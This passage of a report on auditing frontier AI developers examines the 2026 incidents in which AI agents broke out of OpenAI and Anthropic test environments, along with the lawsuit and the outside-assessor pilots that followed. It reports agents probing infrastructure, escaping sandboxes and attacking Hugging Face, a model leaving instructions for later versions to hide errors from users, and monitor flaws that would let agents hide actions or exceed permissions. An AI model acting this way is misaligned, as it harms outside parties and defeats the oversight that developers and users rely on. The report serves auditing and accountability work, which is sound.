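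A catalogue may also leave out controls that people don't think of as security. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The agents were more likely to look for a way out when they were stuck, so checking that the tasks could be solved would have been a useful safety measure, but a list of security controls wouldn't usually include that check. The pilots would be a good place to look for other missing controls.

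OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This may be true, but OpenAI improved its detection methods after studying this incident. An auditor should test the system on misbehaviour its designers have not seen, and count the false alarms. An earlier alert also might not have prevented the breach, since OpenAI had an alert two weeks beforehand and let the run continue.

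### Test environments and contractors

Both companies say that the safeguards on their released products would have flagged or blocked the behaviour. An auditor who examined only those products could therefore have correctly given them a clean conclusion that had no bearing on the breaches. The Cloud Security Alliance risks leaving the same gap if it limits the Annex to systems "in production", as its April plan does.

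Developers have a good reason to remove safeguards in these tests, but the sandbox then has to contain a model whose abilities are still unknown and which has fewer safeguards than the version customers use. The sandbox's isolation should arguably meet a higher standard than the product's. Anthropic has accepted part of this argument and says test environments increasingly need the same security as any other system its models run in.

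An audit's scope should also include training environments. The first known attempts to get round OpenAI's controls in May came from agents in training. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded a model for probing infrastructure it was not supposed to touch, and that this behaviour increased during one of the training runs behind the model mainly responsible for the attack. An audit that covered only the July tests would have missed this behaviour during training.

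Irregular is a separate company, so an auditor working for Anthropic has no automatic right to inspect its machines. Existing audit practice also makes it easy to leave them out. In a SOC 2 report, for example, a company can exclude its suppliers' controls under the carve-out method. Such a report could describe Anthropic's own controls correctly without examining the faulty environment.

The contractor in this case also supplied evidence about the models. Developers hire outside evaluators partly because their tests are more independent, so an auditor may see an evaluator's involvement as a strength. The evaluator also runs the environment in which a dangerous model operates, so the auditor needs to assess both roles. If one evaluator serves several developers, a single mistake could affect all of them.

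A developer could fix much of this in its contracts. It could require the evaluator to admit auditors, name the person who checks network access before each test, and give both companies the logs. The auditor should still test the connection, because in this case both companies believed it was closed.

### What the companies changed

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model. It also removed the package service from the affected research environment. Its new design gives high-risk workloads two separate layers of network isolation, so that if one is broken, the other should still contain the workload.

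OpenAI also set time limits. Its monitoring system should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity, and page someone at any hour for the most severe alerts. If the teams it pages cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An auditor could test these limits much like the sixty-second limit on an emergency stop, though an hour is a long time for agents that can attack other companies. When OpenAI published its report in August, it had not finished other measures, including a tool to stop tests across the whole company.

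In July, Anthropic made less specific commitments to monitor test transcripts continuously, improve its tools for investigating them and check its suppliers more rigorously. An auditor would need to know what share of the transcripts Anthropic monitors and what a supplier must prove before a test begins. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor, also lists a temporary halt in training and organisational changes. Both companies have since turned to outside assessors, whose programmes the next section covers.

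A later episode may be the first real test of OpenAI's changes. California alleges that on 20 September an agent escaped its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. IBTimes UK reported that OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. If this is accurate and the new time limits applied to that run, detection worked but the response was at least an hour too slow, which is much the same weakness as in June.

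### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. He accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards, in breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law, and of creating a public nuisance through unsafe development and testing. No court had ruled on either claim when IBTimes UK published *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

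OpenAI has admitted that its agents carried out the attack and that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* goes further, alleging that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. The second allegation is about operating effectiveness rather than design.

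The state also says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's technical report gives a different order of events, in which the company's own alert on 19 July started the investigation and its staff then contacted Hugging Face. An auditor could check the order by comparing the alert records with the messages between the companies.

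OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit singles out the company over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Anthropic's incidents give this some support, but they do not rebut the claim that OpenAI's public statements were misleading, which depends on what the company promised and did.

According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI set up monitoring systems and secure test environments, give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000, although the state may count violations differently. The changes to monitoring and test environments would probably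 matter more, and someone would have to check that OpenAI had made them.

The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure counts losses of control, not successful attacks. The state says OpenAI had made only 27 of these incidents public by the time of the lawsuit and refused to give investigators details of the rest. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

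Whatever the court decides, an auditor would need the full list of incidents and OpenAI's definition of losing control. Without them, the auditor could not tell whether the published cases were typical or whether the company had left out the ones that revealed the most about its safeguards. An auditor cannot issue a subpoena, but can withhold its conclusion until the company hands over the list.

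## Outside assessors inside OpenAI and Anthropic

After the summer's breaches, OpenAI and Anthropic both promised to host embedded assessors, outsiders who work within the company with access to its internal systems and staff. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed the idea in a September 2026 essay, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) compares that promise with the actual terms. By early December, METR had close to employee-like access at Anthropic, while OpenAI had agreed to four narrower pilots.

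### What embedding adds to a short visit

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack in only six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI allowed two days at first and later invited the three back twice, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) The three investigators had at most 18 person-days and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' output often missed key details or was wrong.

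Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, plans to send six people to OpenAI for four months. If they all work full-time, that is roughly 500 person-days.

Embedded assessors can also study a model earlier in its development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier. An assessor with access to checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) can run the same test on each one to find roughly when a behaviour began.

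Training records also help an assessor interpret a good result. If a model lets people shut it down in every test, it may be generally obedient, or its developer may have trained it to pass that kind of test. John Steidley of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, has said that only access to training data and logs can show which explanation is right, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*.

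Employees can tell an assessor where to look. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews help outside researchers find their blind spots. An assessor who stays for months can also watch people make decisions. When OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue after the June alert, an assessor in the building could have asked them that day why they did so, whereas by August an investigator had to rely on records and memory.

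TecnoAndroid reports that many researchers, including some at Apollo, think permanent outside observers could have prevented the Hugging Face attack. This seems optimistic, because an assessor has no authority to stop a run. But an assessor who noticed the alert and thought it was serious could have complained to senior management, which might have been enough to prevent the attack.

### The tasks OpenAI has set

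OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each assessor gets the access OpenAI thinks its task needs, which can include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for what it does. Under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, METR can sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run, and decides for itself what to investigate within it. OpenAI admits in a footnote that this is "less expansive" than METR's own proposal for a broad survey of misalignment. According to Mother Jones, METR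 had said in October that independent researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a second assessment, of the company's monitoring, but not on its scope.

Three people had more material than they could read in an earlier investigation, so concentrating on one run has some merit. But METR would miss a behaviour that a model learned in another run.

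Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will assess how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting rewards by exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), and what the tests leave out. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will have access for six weeks from early December. They can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can also see selected internal tests, many transcripts from earlier runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe.

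Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This is a good rule for other pilots to copy, because it lets readers see the limits the company set. The two organisations plan a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model to explain its behaviour. Its researchers will monitor training runs and help debug them. It will publish some of what it learns, but mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but an organisation that helps fix a training run is poorly placed to judge it afterwards.

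None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which thezvi considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. An audit against a control catalogue would check this. The proposed assessment of the monitoring comes closest, since it would test a safeguard. But no one in these pilots is assigned to check whether on-call staff pause a run when the rules require it, which was the weak point in June.

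### Apollo's four claims

Apollo will investigate subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the mechanisms that keep it or its successors under control. OpenAI has already reported a similar case. During training, its model GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

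Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) confirms the team of six, the four months and the plan for public reports. OpenAI has put the four areas of the assessment into the form of claims:

1. Training did not encourage subversion.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

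Apollo Research seems to have had a large part in choosing these criteria. On 8 November, it published its own four claims that it thinks any developer must make when arguing that its models are not scheming. This gives the pilot a short list of statements that another team could also test, which METR's open-ended work at the four companies lacked.

To check the claim about training, Apollo will get relevant code and data, along with records of training runs that include the model's reasoning and rewards. It could search for cases where a model attempted subversion and compare the rewards with those for honest attempts at the same task. Higher rewards for subversion would be strong evidence against the claim. The second claim depends on elicitation and on whether the model recognises that it is being tested, which Apollo has already studied with OpenAI.

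Apollo could test the fourth claim by giving OpenAI's monitors transcripts of known subversion and counting how many they flag. The test would not cover a model that acts without writing down its reasons, which was also METR's main worry about Anthropic's early safety argument.

The third claim is the hardest to confirm, because OpenAI limits Apollo's access to agreed claims and to specific models and periods. Suppose those models and periods covered a tenth of internal use, and that models had attempted subversion three times at random moments. Apollo would miss all three about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), even if it recognised every attempt it saw. Apollo's access may therefore be enough to disprove the claim, which would take only one confirmed attempt, but not to show that it is true.

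Nightingale's researchers similarly think the limits could leave Apollo without a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). If that happens, a disclaimer on the third claim would be a respectable result.

### What Apollo can publish

Apollo plans two public reports, one on training incentives and one on the other three claims. Each will give Apollo's methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even when it is evidence for a conclusion, but it cannot ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. These rules come from Apollo's summary, which thezvi quotes.

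OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but again not because the information is unflattering, according to UA.News. Apollo would find it hard to check that OpenAI keeps this promise, because a document that embarrasses a company often contains trade secrets too, and an assessor who never sees the document cannot tell which was the real reason for withholding it.

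The rules for what employees say are stricter. OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else contacts the assessors, OpenAI must be involved before any substantive conversation, NPR reports. Apollo cannot publish information from these discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for two weeks during a training run. Apollo can look for the gap in the monitor's logs and, if it finds one, publish the finding. If the logs fall outside the agreed period, Apollo has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it cannot repeat what the engineer said.

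Requiring confirmation is sensible up to a point, because people misremember and a casual remark is weak evidence for a public accusation. Financial auditors also ask the company to confirm things in writing. But a financial auditor who doubts a confirmation can refuse to give a clean opinion and say why, whereas Apollo may have to omit the fact that caused its doubt. The rule about unapproved contacts is harder to defend, because an employee with a complaint about management would first have to tell management about the conversation.

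OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

### Accenture and METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, in mid-September. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic says embedded evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, so they can observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. Anthropic pays Accenture directly. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, a figure that covers much more than the evaluation.

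At the same time, Anthropic was discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. It soon announced one, saying on 15 October that it had given six METR employees office space, company hardware and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic's staff can share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

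METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices. Anthropic has given up the right to veto them, though it can still require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it does not reveal what was redacted, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

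METR has the highest of three levels of access to Anthropic. At the lowest level, organisations such as SecureBio do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without permission. Infobae describes METR as the only evaluator at the top level so far, but Anthropic had announced employee-like access for Accenture a month earlier, so Accenture's level is unclear. Anthropic is also in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

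In the table, "unclear" marks terms that the companies' announcements and the press coverage leave open.

| Assessor | Scope | Access | Payment | Control over publication | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four claims about subversion | Agreed models, periods and staff | Unclear | OpenAI can request redactions and must attest to staff statements | Four months |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in one training run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | None, by METR's policy | Unclear | Unclear |
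| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts | None; OpenAI covers computing and equipment | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models | Six weeks |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training | "Deep access", undefined | Unclear | Some public findings | Unclear |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Safety practices | Employee-like, as announced | Anthropic pays | Unclear | Unclear |
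| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Comparable to internal risk teams | None, by METR's policy | No veto; redactions in narrow categories | Unclear |

The two restrictions on what Transluce can publish matter because the risk from internal use of models is a large part of the case for embedding assessors, yet the public will learn only about models that have already been released. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear Transluce's complaints about access or redactions.

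None of the four OpenAI assessors appears to have published results from these pilots by early December 2026. The closest to a result at Anthropic is METR's November assessment of the company's research speed. METR started that work two months before Anthropic announced the new access, so the assessment is a poor test of the new terms. It is also heavily redacted, and the three categories above do not obviously cover those redactions. Either older terms applied, or the categories are broader than their short description suggests.

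### Money and other ties

Accenture has the most visible conflict of interest. In December 2025, it formed a business group with Anthropic to help companies adopt Claude and planned to train about 30,000 of its staff to use the model (Anthropic, 2025). If Accenture's evaluators found something alarming about Claude, its consultants would have a harder time selling projects built on the model. NPR found that the companies' press releases about the evaluation did not address the conflict.

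A group of evaluators objected in an open letter, arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide. Financial auditing follows a similar principle. Companies normally pay their own auditors, but American law bars auditors of listed companies from selling those clients many other services, because an auditor may go easy on a client to protect the larger business. Anthropic's payment for the evaluation is therefore not unusual in itself, and by that standard the joint business group is a bigger problem than the fee.

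Nonprofits that take no fee avoid some of this. METR can afford to charge nothing because it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to its August funding update. But it has disclosed that access to unreleased models and free computing give it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies. It also works from a research centre that hosts some of the companies' staff, and some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company employees, NPR reports.

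Apollo became a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, in January 2026. Two of the research projects it cites as preparation for the OpenAI pilot studied OpenAI's own training and its effects. The shared work has given Apollo useful knowledge of OpenAI's methods, but it may also have given both organisations the same idea of what dangerous behaviour looks like, in which case they would miss the same kinds. Four months in the same building could make their views more alike. A second team that has never worked with OpenAI would be a useful check, though few such teams exist.

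OpenAI's published rules have headings for disclosing conflicts and for "cool off periods", which in other industries usually restrict assessors from going straight to work for a company they assessed. Each member of Transluce's team also needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Screening for security is reasonable, but letting OpenAI decide which of its assessors have a conflict gives it a way to keep out people it finds difficult.

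Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Unlike METR, which is at Anthropic because the company agreed to have it there, bank examiners work for a public authority and the bank cannot remove them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that changing this would take a legal requirement for outside evaluations.

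### The dispute over OpenAI's promise

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed are among the harshest critics of its programme. All three had been closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI ostensibly dismissed them for improperly sharing information in an outside safety collaboration, according to thezvi. They regard the programme as a retreat from Altman's promise and say its structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants.

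One of them, Mikita Balesni, says he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week at the company. He asked colleagues why the negotiations were happening at all, given what Altman had publicly promised, and nobody had a good answer.

The main point does not depend on the word of people who have lost their jobs and may have a grievance. Transluce, which has good reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, states that its access "is not comparable to" employee-level access. Von Arx noted that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. The accusation about hiding things is harder to judge, because the rules would make it possible but nobody has shown that OpenAI has used them that way.

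The dismissals could still affect the pilots, because employees who believe colleagues lost their jobs for telling outsiders too much may say less, even in an approved interview. An assessor would have trouble detecting this, since an employee who is holding back can sound the same as one who has nothing to report.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors get deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for judging key safety claims. In its announcement, OpenAI tied the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord, which a later section covers, and did not mention Altman's promise.

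Both companies have sound reasons to limit assessors' access in some ways. Anthropic has cited worries about misuse and competition. Every extra person with access to a model's code or weights also gives thieves another possible way to steal them, and assessors are themselves targets. METR has disclosed two security incidents from earlier in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed METR's public systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

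Security is a good reason for assessors to work on company laptops in company offices, as METR's team does at Anthropic. It is a much weaker reason to bar them from reading Slack on those laptops or talking to engineers who are not on a list. Anthropic faces similar threats and lets its staff speak to METR much as they would to a colleague, so OpenAI's tighter rules are probably a choice rather than a security requirement.

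## The AI Assurance Levels proposal: how much an audit can claim

Two assessors might both report that they found no evidence of deception, even though the first tested the model from outside for three weeks and the second spent four months inside the company. The second report deserves more trust, but a reader can't tell from the wording how much more. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and colleagues proposed the AI Assurance Levels in January 2026 to make the difference explicit. The proposal came out with the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit Brundage set up to promote outside audits of frontier AI. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) covered the launch on 15 January.

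### The four levels

An AI Assurance Level describes how confident the auditor is in a conclusion. For example, an auditor could conclude with a high level of assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. Each higher level requires more access and time, and lets the auditor take less on trust.

| Level | Typical access | Time | A claim it could support | What the auditor still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
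| 1, limited | Several versions of one system through an API (the interface that other software uses to query a model), with safety filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents | A few weeks to a few months | We found no evidence of a particular dangerous capability in the time we had | The company's statements are true |
| 2, moderate | Some of the internals of key systems; samples of logs and training data; the company's safety arguments and decision records; interviews across several departments | Months at least | We repeated the company's tests, and it followed its own release procedure | The samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving us |
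| 3, high | The full internals of every model; any system, process or decision; continuous monitoring | Several years | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| 4, very high | Records that nobody can alter unnoticed; the computing hardware; surprise inspections by several separate teams | Continuous | The company is keeping to agreed limits even if it is trying to cheat | Nobody has found a completely new way round the checks |

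Suppose a company claims that it ran its safety tests on every large model it trained this year. At level 1, the auditor gets a written statement saying so and mostly has to believe it. At level 2, the auditor samples the training logs, checks that the company tested the models in them, and repeats some of the tests. This would expose carelessness, but not a training run left out of the logs.

At level 3, the auditor also accounts for the company's computing power. A company with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours available in a year. If the auditor can account for 97% of them, the remaining 3% is still enough to run 10,000 chips for almost 110 days. The auditor can rule out an undisclosed training run only if the unexplained part is smaller than such a run would need.

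At level 4, the auditor has to consider that the company may have falsified the records or hidden a data centre. The proposed methods include taking apart samples of hardware to look for tampering and paying whistleblowers who report undisclosed computing power. Brundage and colleagues call this "treaty-grade" because they have in mind an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China, in which neither side would trust the other's claims.

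The largest step is between levels 2 and 3. Audits at the lower two levels are meant to catch mistakes and negligence, while those at the upper two should also catch a company that lies. In January, Brundage and colleagues thought that level 1 was already achievable and level 2 could be ready by mid-year. They thought levels 3 and 4 might follow in early and late 2027, respectively, if significant investment began soon. They recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

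The proposal also concedes that level 1 work would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields. It includes level 1 because the work still provides better evidence than a company's self-assessment. That is true, but calling the work an audit may lead the public to expect more assurance than three weeks of testing can provide.

### Why confidence depends on access

Brundage and colleagues describe four ways an auditor can assess a system correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company. The auditor may see only the safest of the company's many models. The company may loosen a filter or give the model a new tool after the audit. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm when other software chains together many of its actions. And a company can protect its product well but guard the model's weights poorly.

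An auditor with access to only the public product could make all four mistakes without noticing. Such an auditor would have missed the summer's breaches by making the first mistake.

A pilot at OpenAI gives some direct evidence of what deeper access can reveal. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the company's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August 2026. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They found a flaw that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's Codex agents to get around security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions.

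Someone testing OpenAI's products from outside would have had little chance of finding the first flaw, because it was in a system that customers never interact with. But no second team with less access looked for the same problems, so the pilot does not show how much of the result came from the access and how much from the two researchers' skill.

### Planted flaws and real ones

Researchers can measure this more directly with an auditing game, in which one team deliberately gives a model a flaw and another team tries to find it. Because the organisers know the right answer, they can count hits, misses and false alarms. They could also give several teams different levels of access to the same model and compare the results. The UK government's AI Security Institute used such a game to evaluate ten ways of detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability (*Auditing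 games for sandbagging detection*, 2025).

Success in such a game may not carry over to a real audit. The organisers have to plant the flaw, perhaps by training the model on special documents, and an auditor who finds those documents has found the flaw. A flaw that emerges gradually from ordinary training might leave no such documents to find. The players usually know what kind of flaw to look for and can stop once they find it, whereas a real auditor never knows whether another one remains.

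False alarms also become a bigger problem outside the game. Suppose a method flags 90% of flawed models and 10% of sound ones. If half the models in the game have a flaw, 90% of the flags are correct. If only one real model in 100 has the flaw, the same method flags about 11 models in 100, and only about 8% of its flags are correct. An auditor who relied on the score from the game would wrongly conclude that many sound models are flawed.

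A game is still a good way to compare methods or auditors, since all are tested on the same model. It is much less reliable for estimating how often an auditor would find a real problem.

### Conclusions with an expiry date

An audit's findings can also become wrong after the auditor leaves. Gomez and colleagues note that major model releases come roughly every 110 days. If a single company released models at that pace, an annual audit of its newest model would be out of date for more than two-thirds of the year.

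Brundage and colleagues propose checking each part of a company as often as it changes. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, and review training runs, releases and incidents as they happen. Software would monitor the fastest-changing parts, such as filter settings and the behaviour of the public product. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and would lapse or drop to a lower level if any of them changed materially.

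It is hard to decide which changes are material. If every small update counts, a company that adjusts its models weekly would almost never hold a valid certificate, but a company that decides for itself has a reason to call every change minor. Brundage and colleagues admit that there is no consensus on this. At level 2, they want auditors to take a kind of statistical fingerprint of the model, to confirm that the company has deployed the one they tested. This could reveal a swapped model, but they say researchers have done little work on detecting other changes, such as new instructions to the model or a different filter.

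Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason. This is harsher than the usual response in financial auditing, where a refusal normally leads to a qualified conclusion or a disclaimer. It would discourage companies from using vague claims of secrecy to withhold information. But the auditor would have to judge the company's reason without seeing the material, so Brundage and colleagues want an independent arbitrator for such disputes.

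### Where current pilots fall on the scale

Brundage and colleagues consider METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report one of the first level 1 audits. The other placements in the table are inferences from the published terms.

| Assessment | Closest level | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report | 1 | Placement by Brundage and colleagues |
| METR's pilot at four companies | Between 1 and 2 | Inference: covered internal models and whole companies, but relied heavily on what the companies reported |
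| METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI's monitoring | 2 for access, 1 for length | Inference: code and staff access, but two people for three weeks |
| Apollo's pilot at OpenAI | 2, for some of its four claims | Inference: four months with training data and checkpoints, within limits set by OpenAI |
| The planned Annex pilots | 1 or 2 at a frontier developer; otherwise outside the scale | Inference: the Cloud Security Alliance has not published access terms |

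Several of these assessments are hard to place on the scale because it combines depth, breadth and time in a single number. The review of OpenAI's monitoring examined one safeguard in depth but covered little of the rest of the company. Even within Apollo's pilot, the level could vary by claim. Apollo can examine training records to check the claim about training incentives, so level 2 fits. But it relies on OpenAI's choice of models and periods to check the claim that models never attempted subversion during internal use, so level 1 might be more accurate. Auditors could avoid much of this confusion by giving a level for each conclusion instead of one for the whole audit.

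None of the pilots reaches level 3, which requires the authority to examine anything. METR's newer arrangement at Anthropic comes closer, but Anthropic withholds details of model architecture, and giving a handful of people employee-like access falls well short of continuously monitoring every model.

The Annex is a control catalogue that sets out what to check, whereas an assurance level describes how thoroughly the auditor checked it. An auditor could test the same emergency stop at level 1, by reading the procedure and interviewing staff, or at level 3, by monitoring every deployment all year. An Annex report that marked the stop as "in place" would therefore be much more useful if it also gave the level. The scale would not cover a pilot at a company that only uses other companies' models, because Brundage and colleagues wrote it for companies that build frontier systems.

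### What internal auditors could supply

Much of the work at the higher levels must be done too often for visiting auditors to do it, but an internal audit department could do some of it. Usually, a chief audit executive proposes a plan based on the company's main risks, the board approves it, and the department tests the controls in the plan throughout the year. Gomez and colleagues describe how a frontier developer could build such a department with its own staff, an outside firm, or both.

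The AI Assurance Levels proposal describes advantages to combining internal and external auditors, with an internal chief audit executive bringing in outside specialists. The chief can see the most sensitive material, while each specialist sees only what the task requires. Sensitive work can also take place in a "clean room", a closed environment where people can examine information but not take it away. The drawback is that the outside specialists, who are the most independent, may see the least material.

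The department's records would be the most valuable thing it produces for an outside auditor. They could include an up-to-date list of systems, the results of each test, and the failures that managers promised to fix. Internal auditors could also run far more drills than outside auditors can. Over a year, they could complete the 299 failure-free drills needed to support a claim that the emergency stop fails less than 1% of the time, and the outside auditor could attend a random few unannounced.

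The outside auditor can't adopt the internal audit department's results as they are, because Brundage and colleagues do not consider internal audit independent enough to provide credible assurance on its own. The outside auditor should repeat a sample of the tests, but even if all the repeated results match, errors may remain in the rest. If the department tested 200 controls and got 17 of the results wrong, an auditor who repeated 30 of the tests, chosen at random, would miss all 17 errors about one time in 18.

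The sample also doesn't cover controls that the department never tested. For example, an internal audit department that had never tested the environments for cyber evaluations could have had excellent records and still been no help in July. The outsider should therefore compare the audit plan with an independent list of the company's systems and ask who, if anyone, removed items from the draft plan. The outsider should also find out who can dismiss the chief audit executive and whether managers changed any findings before the board saw them.

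### Secrets and costs

Letting assessors in creates a risk of theft, and AI companies also worry that evaluators could take what they learn to a rival, The Straits Times reports. In the review of OpenAI's monitoring, the two researchers used OpenAI devices that never left the building, and staff accompanied them on site. These precautions make it difficult to copy files, but evaluators could still share what they remember.

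Brundage and colleagues suggest background checks, splitting sensitive information between auditors, and penalties for anyone who leaks it. They also hope for technical solutions such as zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that could let a company prove, without revealing its data, that it trained a model only on an approved dataset. These proofs are still too slow for large models. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has worked with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute to test a related approach, which uses protected hardware to keep each side's secrets from the other. They tested it only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

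Secrecy also limits what the public learns from a successful audit. OpenAI received a 61-page report on its monitoring, while the public got a broad summary. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. The pilot showed that deep access can reveal serious flaws, and that readers may have to rely on the company's own statement that it fixed them.

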